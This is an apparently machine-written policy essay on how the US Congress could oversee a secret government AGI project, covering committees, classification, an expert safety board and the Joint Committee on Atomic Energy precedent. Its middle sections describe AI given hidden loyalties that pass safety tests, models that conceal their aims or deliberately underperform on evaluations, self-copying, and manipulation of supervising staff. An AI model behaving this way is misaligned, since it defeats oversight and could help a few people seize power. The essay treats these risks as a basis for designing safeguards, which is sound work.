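# Designing Legislative Oversight for a Classified National AGI Project

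## What a classified national AGI project would be, and how Congress handles secret programs

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all intellectual work. A classified national AGI project would be a secret program to build AGI, run or directed by a government. Legislative oversight is how an elected legislature finds out what the executive branch is doing and, where it sees fit, changes or stops it. The usual tools are hearings, document requests, reporting duties and votes on money. When the program is secret, all of this happens in private, among the few people with permission to take part. The United States Congress has the longest record of overseeing secret programs, first with nuclear weapons and later with spying and secret military technology, and most of the precedents come from there.

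The definition depends more on who directs the work than on who owns the facilities. A company that trained models in its own data centers under a classified contract, with officials setting the goals and deciding who may know about them, would be part of the project, and so would a federal laboratory doing the same work. A company building AGI on its own account would not be, however secretive it was, because Congress can subpoena trade secrets. Buying AI for classified work would not count either. The Pentagon already runs classified work on companies' models, and *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) describes a fast-tracked migration from one supplier to others.

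As of early December 2026, no public confirmation of such a project has turned up. This is weaker evidence that none exists than it would be for an ordinary program, because the government can classify a program's existence. The Manhattan Project, the wartime effort to build the atomic bomb, spent about $2 billion while most of Congress did not know what the money was for.

### Proposals and facts, 2024 to 2026

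The best-known official endorsement of the idea came in November 2024 from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created to advise it. The commission called for "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" advanced AI (quoted in Gibbons 2026, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*). In a February 2025 Axios interview, Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the idea to the others, pictured contracts with AI companies like those the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program had with industry, and said the commission had "sort of left that to the executive branch". Asked whether people might lose control of AGI, Kuiken conceded that there were risks along the way but preferred that the American government have the capability before the Chinese government did. In the published interview, neither Kuiken nor the commission's vice chair, Randall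 Schriver, said how Congress would oversee the program they wanted it to establish.

The commission's recommendations aren't binding. Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" that same month, a remark Gibbons also quotes, but that didn't create a program either. The closest thing the government has announced is the Genesis Mission, in November 2025. According to the government site *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, it joins 15 federal agencies with companies, universities and the Energy Department's national laboratories to apply AI to scientific problems. It has many of the parts a classified AGI project would need, but it is public and its stated aim is science. A program like this would be a convenient place to start such a project quietly, so Congress would do well to watch for changes in its goals or secrecy.

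The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal 2026, the yearly law on military policy, mentions AGI. President Trump signed it in December 2025. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* reports that the compromise text gave the defense secretary until April 1, 2026 to set up an AI Futures Steering Committee under the deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The other members are the services' second-ranking officers, several undersecretaries and the Pentagon's chief AI officer.

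The steering committee's main task is to write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing AI more advanced than any that exists, including systems that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence". It must also study the technical routes that might lead to AGI, what rival countries are doing to get there, and how human commanders could override such systems. None of these tasks requires it to build AGI. Everyone with a named seat works for the executive branch, so Congress has no part in the deliberations. The deputy secretary must send the congressional defense committees a report by January 31, 2027.

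Trump's executive order of June 2026 deals with models that companies build for themselves. It called for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine top models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement (Lawfare, 2026, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*). The administration has kept the framework secret. In October, two Democratic senators demanded to know how far industry had influenced it (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*), and in early November the news site The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about it.

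The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, has a key role in the testing. Its deputy director would not say which companies take part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). The White House has also been working with firms on secret safety measures, while lawmakers complained of an "ad-hoc" strategy (Tucker, 2026, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*).

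Testing a company's model is very different from building one on paper, but in practice a testing program could turn into a development project without any announcement. An agency that sees models early and holds the classified test results has considerable influence over what a company does next, especially when the government has shown that it can pull a model off the market, as it did with Anthropic's two most advanced models in June. Congress therefore can't rely on a founding document or launch date to learn that the project has begun.

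### Who in the executive branch is in charge of AI

The government's civilian AI testers work in the Commerce Department, at the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its chain of command has become hard to follow. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reported in October that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited both men to co-manage the center about six months earlier.

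A month later, an Associated Press story published by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), cited two former officials who said the White House arrangement was informal and recent. The two accounts differ on how formal the change is but agree on its direction. Both rely on unnamed people, though these include serving as well as former officials.

The center was already weak. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. In April the administration hired a director and fired that person within days. The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of the center's parent institute has been filling in since. The center also stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Critics fear that the White House could soften or bury findings that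 embarrass the industry, while others think that being closer to the president might bring the center more prominence and money. Both could be right. For Congress, this means the one civilian unit whose job is testing frontier models (the most capable ones) is no longer clearly independent of the people whose decisions its tests might call into question.

A federal task force now sits above the center. ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026) quotes Trump's October announcement that the force will keep America ahead by "coordinating the effort of the Federal Government." Xinhua's *Trump announces new federal task force to coordinate AI efforts* (2026) names its leaders as Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who is in charge, the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the Office of Personnel Management, and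 the Pentagon's chief technology officer. They report to Trump and the White House chief of staff. The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) noted at the time that Trump had not specified the force's powers or outlined any oversight of it.

Despite its name, the Super Intelligence Force is just an AI task force. Days earlier, Trump had signed an order that replaces the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in government usage, as the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) explains. The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days, which ran out in late November, to write a legal definition of the term, according to Stanciuc's *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (2026). If that definition covers AI in general, a statute that attached special duties to "super intelligence" would apply even to spam filters, so Congress would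 have to write its own measure of capability.

Legislators have had trouble working out whom to address. In October Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, and Mike Rounds, the Republican who chairs the Armed Services subcommittee on cybersecurity, wrote jointly to Clayton and Kratsios. They asked for more money and expertise at CAISSI and for independent testing capacity there and at the national laboratories, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*. They addressed Clayton as chair of the White House Task Force for Super Intelligence, which appears to be the formal name of the same body. The intelligence committees normally oversee Clayton, and neither senator was writing on their behalf.

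People also argued during 2026 over whether the public should own part or all of the AI companies. Ownership alone would not determine whether the work was secret. The government took a stake of roughly a tenth in the chipmaker Intel in 2025 without making Intel's work secret, and it could direct classified work at a firm in which it owned no shares. A publicly owned AI company that published its safety tests and answered to ordinary committees would be easier to oversee than a private contractor in a secret program. A change of ownership matters to legislators mostly because it could come with new powers to direct the work.

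### Classification, clearances and special access programs

American secrecy rests mainly on presidential orders. Executive Order 13526, which Barack Obama signed in 2009, sets three classification levels by the harm a leak could reasonably be expected to cause: damage to national security for Confidential, serious damage for Secret, and exceptionally grave damage for Top Secret. A statute, the Atomic Energy Act, instead governs information about the design of nuclear weapons, making it secret from the moment it exists, without an official having to classify it. The AGI project would by default come under the presidential system, so a president could tighten or loosen its secrecy alone unless Congress passed a statute for AI.

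A security clearance is an agency's finding, after a background investigation, that it can trust a person with secrets up to a certain level. To see a particular secret at that level, the person must also have a need-to-know, meaning that whoever holds the information has decided that the person requires it for an official task. Thousands of people could hold Top Secret clearances and work in the same building as the project without learning what it does.

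A special access program is a classified program with stricter access limits than are normal for its secrecy level, including a list of approved people and often special rules for handling documents. The order allows one only where an official finds that the threat to the information is exceptional and that the ordinary rules won't protect it. The government acknowledges that some of these programs exist but hides their details, and it keeps the existence of others secret. The Pentagon reports yearly on its programs to the defense committees of Congress, but the defense secretary can waive the normal reporting for the most sensitive ones and inform only a handful of senior members. AGI work inside the Pentagon could very plausibly end up among these waived programs, which are the hardest to oversee.

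### Why members of Congress need no clearance

Senators and representatives have access to classified information because of the office they hold, and they don't go through background investigations. The reasoning is constitutional, since executive branch vetting would give the president a veto over who oversees the president. The Constitution sets the qualifications for Congress (age, citizenship, and residence), and voters decide the rest. House members must still sign an oath of secrecy before they see classified material.

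Holding office makes a member of Congress eligible to see classified information, but agencies still require a need to know, and in practice they treat a seat on the right committee as proof of it. A representative on the Agriculture Committee who asked to read the project's files would most likely be refused and would have no quick way to compel access.

Unlike members, committee aides need a clearance, as other officials do, and an executive agency investigates them. For a program that requires special access, they also need approval for that program. This gives the executive branch some control over how much help a member gets. That control would matter more for AGI than for most secrets, because a legislator who is briefed alone on model evaluations, and can't take notes back to anyone who understands them, may learn little despite having been formally informed.

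### Committees and the two kinds of money bill

Congress does nearly all its oversight in committees. Standing committees, such as Armed Services in each chamber, are permanent, and the chamber's rules set their subjects. A chamber creates a select committee by resolution, usually for a particular purpose and often for a limited time. The two intelligence committees (the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence and the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence) are select committees that have become permanent in practice, and party leaders have strong influence over who serves on them. Joint committees draw members from both chambers. Most study issues and cannot send bills to the floor, but the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the nuclear program from 1946 to 1977, could.

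Congress also divides control of a program's money between authorizing and appropriations committees. An authorizing committee writes the law that sets up a program, says what it may do and often suggests how much it should cost. The appropriations committees write separate laws that let the Treasury pay for it. Both kinds of bill can have a classified annex, which members may read but the public may not. The Constitution forbids spending without an appropriation, which makes the appropriators hard to ignore, but Congress often funds programs whose authorization has lapsed.

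A single secret project could easily answer to four or more committees, each seeing one part. It could also get around the appropriators in a way the nuclear program could not, because today's AI companies raise enormous sums privately. If the project took the form Kuiken described, with contracts to firms that already own the computers, the public money involved might be modest compared with what the companies were spending themselves. Threatening to cut off that money would then give legislators little leverage.

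### The people who normally keep watch

Most government programs face outside scrutiny that Congress doesn't have to fund. Reporters investigate them, people they harm go to court, and voters punish failures they hear about. Even military AI contracts get some of this scrutiny. The Intercept sued for records of them and got them (Biddle 2026, *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*). A similar lawsuit for the project's records would probably fail because the Freedom of Information Act exempts properly classified documents. Secrecy also makes it hard for people to challenge a program in court. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a secret surveillance program because the plaintiffs couldn't show that it had affected them.

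Some of this secrecy would be warranted. Publishing model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI system) would give rivals the system, and a detailed report on how a model helps with biological weapons could itself be dangerous. These risks are a reasonable argument for letting a few legislators oversee the project on everyone else's behalf. But secrecy also deprives those legislators of complaints from the public. In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz distinguished between "police patrol" oversight, where legislators inspect agencies on their own initiative, and "fire alarm" oversight, where they respond to complaints from citizens and interest groups. They argued that Congress sensibly prefers alarms, which take less effort and point to problems that somebody cares about.

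Classification removes nearly all of the alarms, the outside warnings that prompt Congress to investigate. Members of Congress could ask in August why CAISSI's reports had stopped because the reports had been public and people noticed their absence. Nobody outside a secret project would miss a report they never knew to expect. A member who finds a serious flaw in a secret program also can't tell voters about it, and so loses the usual reward for diligence. Oversight must therefore rely on patrols, in which a few people with little time look for problems themselves. They will have to choose in advance which of the project's decisions to inspect.

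## Listing the project decisions that need an outside check

Members of Congress who can inspect only a few things should start with the harms they most want to prevent, then identify the decisions that lead to them. An AGI project could do great harm in two ways. The people in charge could use the AI to take power that nobody gave them, or they could lose control of it through an accident, a theft or the system's own behavior.

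### How a few people could use the project to seize power

Even a dictator needs soldiers and officials to carry out orders, and some of them may refuse. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research organization Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI able to outperform top human experts in fields like weapons design, hacking and political strategy would let a small group, or even one person, do without that cooperation.

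One risk is that the government or the army is staffed with AI that obeys a particular leader. This needn't begin as a plot. In one scenario, the military buys robots to replace soldiers during a crisis, and engineers train them to follow both the law and the head of state without deciding which takes priority. When the two conflict, the robots sometimes carry out an illegal order.

A leader could also give an AI system a secret loyalty, so that it works normally and passes its safety tests while serving someone its users don't know about. If the project's AI already did most of the research, the director could tell it to build the same loyalty into the next generation, and eventually into systems that other agencies use.

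Exclusive access to the best AI is the remaining route to a coup. If only a handful of officials could use that AI for hacking and weapons design, they might take over the military's automated systems or secretly build their own. They wouldn't need to defeat the whole army, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep everyone else from intervening.

The three researchers combine these routes in a hypothetical government program called Project Prometheus. Its director replaces the human researchers with AI that answers only to him and has it plant a hidden loyalty in every later system. The armed forces then buy drones and tanks that contain those systems. When the president moves toward war, the director's robots surround the White House. Congress could have stepped in when the director automated the research, when he made the AI answer only to him, or when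 the military bought the drones and tanks.

Nobody has staged a coup like this, so the case for worrying rests mostly on how its parts would fit together, though there is evidence for some of them. Researchers have trained models that hide their aims until a chosen moment, although Forethought judged in 2025 that this sort of deception was still basic and easy to discover. In an experiment by Marks and colleagues, teams that had a model's training data found its hidden objective, while a team that could only question the model did not. An outside inspector who can only chat with a model would therefore be a weak safeguard. People's refusal to obey also matters in practice. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* (2026) gives the example of South Korea, where several commanders refused orders during the constitutional crisis of 2024 and probably prevented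 something worse.

A single national project would make all three routes easier. No rival developer would have AI good enough to check the project's systems for hidden loyalties, and every agency would depend on the same supplier. Without rivals competing for customers, the project would also have less reason to share its best models. But centralizing could ease the race between companies, pay for more safety work and protect the models better from theft. Forethought would avoid centralizing unless it was necessary to reduce other risks.

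If a government went ahead anyway, the researchers would prefer a partnership with companies to nationalization, and they would let several organizations sell access to the resulting AI. They also want oversight by legislative committees, courts and ideally allied countries, along with formal rules requiring the AI to follow the law and not serve anyone's political gain. In a footnote, they suggest that the legislature could approve the hiring and firing of top officials, and perhaps especially high-stakes decisions, but they don't say which decisions those would be.

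### Accidents and loss of control

A project can also go badly wrong when nobody in it means harm. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) points out in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that the danger can begin well before anyone outside has access to a model. A thief could steal the weights. A capable enough model could copy itself to other computers or manipulate the staff who supervise it. It could also speed up AI research until people can't follow the work. If AI made research 30 times as fast, the project might need at least 30 times as many hours of human review to keep up. Hastings-Woodhouse would set a hard limit on the speed-up.

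Tests can't settle whether a model is safe, because a model that recognizes a test may behave well only during the test, or deliberately do badly to hide its abilities. The project's leaders could also misjudge their rivals. Several Manhattan Project scientists later believed that inaccurate estimates of German and Soviet progress had driven them to take too many risks. A legislature therefore has reason to examine both the model and the intelligence behind a decision to hurry.

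### An expert board with four checkpoints

Hastings-Woodhouse would have Congress create a civilian board of technical experts with legal power to approve or block the project's main steps. The closest model for its membership is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees safety at nuclear weapons sites. The president nominates up to five members, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to one party. The Energy Department must answer that board's recommendations but can reject them. The AGI board's decisions would be binding, more like those of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which regulates nuclear power plants.

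The board would vote at four checkpoints in the life of a model:

- before pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data;
- after pre-training, before the staff refine the model and add safety features;
- before internal deployment, meaning use of the model inside the project, for example to do AI research;
- before each expansion of permissions, when the model would gain access to more systems, data or computing power.

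At each decision that needs an outside check, the technical staff would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the next step is safe. If they couldn't make the case, the project would stop. Going ahead would take a supermajority of the board. A simple majority would be enough for decisions that are easy to reverse, such as approving a new testing method.

The last checkpoint's mention of computing power has become more important. Extra computing on a task helped early reasoning models only up to about the amount used to train them. In November 2026 James Tillman wrote in Forethought's newsletter, *ForeWord*, that some models now keep improving far beyond that point. If it became worthwhile to use a hundred or ten thousand times the training amount on one problem, a model could pass its tests with an ordinary amount of computing and still have dangerous abilities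 with a much larger amount. The project could get there without training anything new, by giving an approved model more computers, so a checkpoint tied only to training would miss the change.

The pause rules are for emergencies between checkpoints. Technical staff at any level could halt a training run through one designated contact. The contact would stay away from the model during the assignment, in case it had learned to manipulate people. Whoever called the halt would have to explain why to the project's compliance and risk teams within an hour, and a credible warning would reach the board and a senior executive official within several more hours. Only the board could then decide whether to resume training or extend the pause. The president could also order an immediate halt.

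Such a rule would also let a saboteur stop work, at least briefly. Hastings-Woodhouse considers a milder version in which staff can only request a pause, but warns that this might be too slow if a model became dangerous within hours. The stronger version seems worth an hour's interruption.

### What Congress would add

Hastings-Woodhouse limits the board's role to technical safety as far as possible and leaves power concentration outside the scope of the proposal. The wider policy establishment would decide how to use AI for strategic ends. Warnings about dangerous capabilities would go to the board, selected executive officials, internal auditors and a risk monitoring team, but the proposal does not list any member of Congress as a recipient.

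A model that did exactly what the president told it to could satisfy a safety board and still be a tool for a coup, because engineers might fairly call it under control. Congress can ask whom the AI serves and what officials may do with it. Members from the other party also have a motive to object that the president's appointees lack. Forethought recommends giving information about a project's capabilities, uses and safeguards to several legislators from every major party.

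Existing rules on government use of AI are limited. According to Forethought's 2026 proposals, only a Defense Department directive governs autonomous weapons, and the department could rescind it at any time. No rules deal specifically with general-purpose AI in the military. AI companies can't easily monitor what agencies do with their models, since government contracts often forbid them to keep any data.

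The proposals include logging all government use of AI in federal records, automatically alerting a court or congressional committee to suspicious AI behavior, and strengthening the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress. AI could be easier to audit than human officials because it leaves detailed records that other AI systems can search. This would work only if the project's leaders couldn't alter the logs. The AI searching them would also have to come from outside the project, because a system with a hidden loyalty would be unreliable at auditing its successors.

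Forethought also wants someone to write a template now for a government AI project, with outside audits, expiry dates and a board that represents several interests. A government would probably set up such a project during a crisis and use whatever plan already existed. The annual defense and intelligence bills are the most likely place to enact some of these rules in advance, because Congress has to pass them and adding provisions to them is easier than passing a separate law.

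### Eight decisions and the check that fits each

Congress can be involved in a decision through notice, a delay or a vote. With notice, the project has to tell certain members what it is doing. With a delay, it must also wait a set number of days before acting, so that members have time to object or legislate. With a vote, it can't act until Congress passes a law allowing it to. Votes suit decisions that are hard to reverse and can wait. When a decision is urgent or easy to reverse, notice will usually have to be enough.

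| Decision | Reversibility | Time available | Role for Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting the project, or turning an existing program into it | Fair at first, poor once it has absorbed companies' staff and computers | Months | Vote |
| Training a model at a new scale | Good while the weights stay secure | Weeks to months | Notice and a short delay after the board approves |
| Internal deployment | Uncertain, because the model may help build its successors | Days to weeks | Short delay at first, then notice of new permissions |
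| Use in weapons | Poor once forces depend on it | Months in peacetime, hours in war | Vote on general rules, notice of each new system |
| Use in domestic surveillance or policing | Poor for the people affected | Months | Vote |
| Changing whom the model obeys | Possibly none | Weeks | Vote |
| Sharing or selling access | Good for supervised access, none for copies of the weights | Weeks | Notice for access, delay for weights |
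| Emergency suspension of rules | Good only if the suspension ends automatically | Hours | Immediate notice, then a vote on any extension |

These ratings are rough judgments, and members who had seen classified test results might change some of them. The row on obedience probably needs the most careful drafting. Developers describe how a model should behave in a document called a model specification, which they revise often. Congress should vote on a revision only if it would change whose instructions take priority in a conflict or weaken the model's duty to follow the law. There is probably no legitimate reason to make such a change overnight.

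Congress also couldn't approve every military use of AI, so it would have to vote on rules for weapons. Forethought proposes that no one person should control enough autonomous weapons to stage a coup, and that orders to large groups of them should need approval from several officials. It also proposes that the military should buy from suppliers that use AI from different projects, and that every system should have an off-switch that doesn't depend on the AI's judgment. A single national project would make the supplier rule very hard to follow, which is one more reason to have Congress vote on whether to create one.

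Domestic surveillance requires a vote even though an agency could shut down a program in a day. People who suspect they are targets have little chance in court, as the plaintiffs in *Clapper* found. AI also makes it easier to search data that agencies already hold or can buy from commercial brokers, so an existing legal power could become far more intrusive without any change in the law.

Wider access to hacking or weapons-design models helps terrorists and foreign governments, but very narrow access makes a coup possible. The project should therefore tell Congress when it restricts a model to fewer people, as well as when it widens access. The table leaves out pausing because staff should be able to stop a training run without asking Congress. They could tell Congress afterward.

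Forethought accepts that some safeguards may slow the government's adoption of AI, and that a democracy also has to survive foreign competition. Requiring a vote on all eight decisions would cause much more delay, and members who had to approve something every week would soon stop reading the files.

### Whether an expert board could do this alone

A board of specialists could judge a safety case better than most legislators could. It could also meet quickly and keep secrets among fewer people. If it worked as Hastings-Woodhouse intends, Congress might reasonably write the law, confirm good members and otherwise leave the board alone. But good members would be harder to find than they are for nuclear safety. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a survey of 111 AI experts in which most hadn't heard of basic concepts about catastrophic risk.

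The more serious objection is that the board would answer to the president, who would choose its members and might be able to fire them. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court ended Federal Trade Commission members' protection against removal without cause. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* describes the long-term effect as difficult to predict, with dozens of other agencies under similar boards.

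The board would also be most vulnerable to pressure from the president when it was doing its job properly. Hastings-Woodhouse expects that the project may be able to train very advanced models before anyone can write a convincing safety case for them, so a board that followed its rules would have to stop work, perhaps for a long time. Meanwhile, the president would be hearing that China was catching up. The president could easily get work restarted by replacing a few members, and Senate confirmation would prevent this only if the Senate was willing to reject the replacements.

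The board should decide whether a model is safe enough for the next step, but only Congress should decide whether to start the project, whom its AI obeys, and what officials may do with it at home and in war. Members of Congress should still see every board vote and any dissents, so that they would notice if a new majority suddenly approved what the old one had refused.

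## Choosing the committee

Someone in Congress has to receive every board vote and dissent, and under current rules no committee has a clear claim to them. Congress has four realistic options. It could create a permanent joint committee like the former Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (JCAE). It could assign oversight of the project to the intelligence committees and give them more power. It could set up a temporary joint committee for a couple of years. Or it could let existing committees share the work, which will happen if it makes no decision.

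### Where the project would land today

Responsibility for AI is scattered across House committees. The U.S. House of Representatives' *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026), H.R. 8516, went to seven committees in April: Science, Energy and Commerce, Agriculture, Oversight, Education and Workforce, Judiciary, and Ways and Means. This is partly because the bill covers everything from testing standards to a tax credit, and each committee considers only the provisions in its own field. The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, is a better test because it deals with federal oversight of the most capable models. It still went to two committees, Energy and Commerce and Science, according to LegiScan's bill-tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Neither bill went to the armed services or intelligence committees, which would have the strongest claims to oversee a classified project.

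Committees would divide oversight of a secret project along different lines. According to a May 2026 guide from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology, the armed services committees oversee the Pentagon and parts of the Energy Department, and the intelligence committees oversee the NSA and the director of national intelligence. The Senate's energy committee oversees the national laboratories, the House Science Committee covers the Energy Department's research, and the judiciary committees oversee the Justice Department. Including the appropriations committees, a project that trained a model at a national laboratory, tested it with the NSA and lent it to the FBI could answer to ten or more committees.

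Sharing the work this way requires no new law, and committees with different interests ask different questions. The judiciary committees, for example, would probably care more than the armed services committees about police use of the model. But no committee would have a right to see all the project's records, and each could reasonably assume that another was looking at the dangerous part. Officials who didn't want to answer a question could say that it was another committee's responsibility.

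### One operation, two sets of overseers

The worst gap in oversight is between Title 10 and Title 50 of the United States Code. Title 10 covers the armed forces. Title 50 covers war and national defense and contains the National Security Act of 1947, the main law on the intelligence agencies. The title an operation comes under largely determines who in Congress hears about it.

The same use of the project's AI could be reported to different committees, depending on which agency carried it out and under what legal authority. Suppose officials used the AI to break into the computers that run a foreign power grid and leave hidden software there. If Cyber Command, the military's hacking force, did this as a military operation under Title 10, the Pentagon would report it to the armed services committees and the appropriators who fund the military. If the CIA did it as a covert action, meaning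 an operation to influence events abroad in which the government intends to hide its role, Title 50 would require the president to approve it in a written finding, and the intelligence committees would receive the report.

The law's definition of covert action excludes "traditional military activities", and in 2018 Congress declared that secret military operations in cyberspace count as such activities. That moved oversight of much government hacking toward the armed services committees. It also left the executive branch some freedom to choose its overseers by choosing how to label an operation. The same officer has traditionally led both Cyber Command and the NSA, and military personnel can work under the CIA's authority, as the Navy commandos who killed Osama bin Laden did in 2011. In 2009, the House intelligence committee complained that the Pentagon was calling so much of its secret work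 preparation for military operations that the distinction had almost lost its meaning.

Even the two intelligence committees have different jurisdictions. Kaiser (2008) points out in *Congressional Oversight of Intelligence*, a Congressional Research Service study, that the House committee's jurisdiction includes tactical military intelligence, the kind commanders use in the field, while the Senate committee's does not. So an AI system that picked out targets for a brigade could come before the intelligence committee in the House but only the armed services committee in the Senate.

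Congress can tolerate this untidy arrangement for most weapons. It is worse for a general-purpose model, because a flaw that shows up in a CIA operation is probably also present in the copy Cyber Command uses. Congress could fix this without merging the two titles by giving one committee jurisdiction over the project's models and every operation that uses them, whoever carries it out and under whatever authority.

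### How the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy worked

Congress faced much the same choice in 1945. During the war, the chairmen of the House and Senate Appropriations and Military Affairs committees had acted as an informal joint committee for the Manhattan Project and passed its hidden budget requests. A month after Hiroshima, Senator Arthur Vandenberg proposed a formal joint committee to study atomic energy. The Senate agreed, but the House never acted, because the Truman administration's allies there wanted to keep the subject with the existing committees. The Senate then set up its own special committee under Brien McMahon, a first-term senator whose bill became the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The act created a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, to run the nuclear program, and the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (JCAE) to oversee it.

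The Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations*, a 2004 study of whether Congress could revive the model, describes the committee's structure in detail. It had 18 members, nine from each chamber, and no party could hold more than five of a chamber's seats. When one party controlled both chambers, it therefore had at most ten members to the other's eight. A motion needed ten votes, from any mix of senators and representatives, so the majority party had to keep all its members together or win votes from the other party.

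The law also required the commission to keep the committee "fully and currently informed" about its activities, so members could ask about decisions that were still pending. In 1954 Congress extended the duty to the Defense Department's atomic work and ordered every other agency to give the committee any atomic energy information it requested. The duty was in a statute, so it bound the executive branch and was harder to ignore than a congressional resolution without the president's signature would have been.

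The JCAE also received every atomic energy bill in either chamber, and its members sent identical reports to the House and the Senate. This let Congress move unusually fast. Normally the two chambers pass different versions of a bill and appoint a conference committee to reconcile them. Between 1958 and 1977, only four of the commission's annual authorization bills needed a conference, and the negotiators for those came from the JCAE.

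Members had no term limits and didn't have to give up another committee seat to join, so turnover was low. The committee had about 20 staff at a time when most standing committees could hire no more than ten. It could also hold up certain executive decisions through a legislative veto, a device the Supreme Court ruled unconstitutional in 1983.

The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's (JCAE) monopoly on information strengthened its other powers. Senator Stuart Symington served on the Armed Services Committee for 18 years without learning how many atomic weapons the military had or where it kept them. He found out after joining the JCAE in 1971. Other members of Congress knew little about the subject and couldn't see the files, so they nearly always followed the JCAE when it was united.

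A designer could copy most of this into a new statute, but the text alone doesn't account for the committee's power. The JCAE had most of the same powers from 1947 to 1949 but was fairly passive until late 1949, when it began to take the lead. In the mid-1950s it fought the administration over information that Lewis Strauss, the commission's chairman, refused to share. In 1962 the political scientist H. L. Nieburg attributed its success to an executive branch that couldn't or wouldn't resist it. A president who thought the country was in a race for AGI might resist strongly.

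### How Congress abolished the JCAE

In 1974 Congress split up the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Other committees had started taking over parts of the jurisdiction of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (JCAE), and critics thought the JCAE had grown too close to the nuclear program. Congress abolished it in 1977 with *Public Law 95-110*, by which time six of its 18 seats were empty.

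The law that abolished the JCAE preserved Congress's right to information by requiring the energy secretary and the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission to keep every committee with jurisdiction over their work fully and currently informed. It put a similar duty on the Defense and State departments for nuclear security. It also sent the JCAE's files to the committees that took over its subjects, with copies where more than one had a claim. Congress could likewise give several committees a legal right to the same documents about the AGI project from the start.

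### Why Congress refused to build another one

The idea of copying the JCAE for intelligence is almost as old as the CIA. The most serious early attempt came in 1956, when Senator Mike Mansfield and 35 co-sponsors proposed a joint committee on intelligence and the Senate voted it down. Warner explains the opposition in *The Watchdog Committee Question*, a mid-1960s article written for CIA officers. The chairmen of the small subcommittees that already watched the CIA took the proposal as a criticism of their work. Speaker John McCormack thought that joint committees weakened a legislature the Constitution had deliberately divided in two, and House members expected senators to treat them as juniors. The executive branch also opposed the proposal.

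Warner also saw why the nuclear precedent didn't fit intelligence. The JCAE mostly dealt with one agency, which needed a steady supply of legislation. An intelligence committee would have to look into five or six departments, each answering to committees that wouldn't give up their share of the jurisdiction.

The 9/11 Commission revived the proposal in its final report in July 2004. The report called congressional oversight of intelligence "dysfunctional" and proposed either a joint committee modeled on the JCAE or a single intelligence committee in each chamber that would both authorize programs and appropriate money for them. Senators John McCain and Joseph Lieberman introduced a bill that would have barred Congress from adjourning until both chambers had adopted one of the two options.

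Neither chamber gave its intelligence committee the power to appropriate money. In October 2004 the Senate cut its intelligence committee from 17 members to 15 and relaxed the limits on serving there, but left funding decisions with its Appropriations Committee. In 2007 the House created a panel of ten appropriators and three intelligence committee members within its Appropriations Committee. The panel could only make recommendations. That year the Senate's intelligence and appropriations committees agreed to open more of their hearings and draft bills to each other. The intelligence committee's chairman praised the results, but its senior Republican, who was also an appropriator, called the agreement "ineffective."

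Members' reluctance to give up power was probably the main reason. A joint committee would have abolished both intelligence committees, and the commission's other plan would have taken spending bills away from the appropriators, so either plan required powerful members to vote away their own authority. But members also doubted the design. The surviving joint committees had almost no part in lawmaking, and a senior Republican aide said in Roll Call's *Panel That Folded in 1977 Is Suddenly Hot Again* that a joint committee would weaken oversight. The Congressional Research Service added that members had been content to leave nuclear physics to the JCAE but would not defer on terrorism, which many of them knew about and nearly all cared about. AI looks more like terrorism in this respect, though the details of a secret model might be as unfamiliar to most members as warhead design was.

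The JCAE succeeded partly because Congress created it before any other committee had overseen atomic energy for long. Congress has a similar chance with AGI, but only until members of the armed services or intelligence committees have overseen a project for a few years and don't want to give it up.

### The intelligence committees

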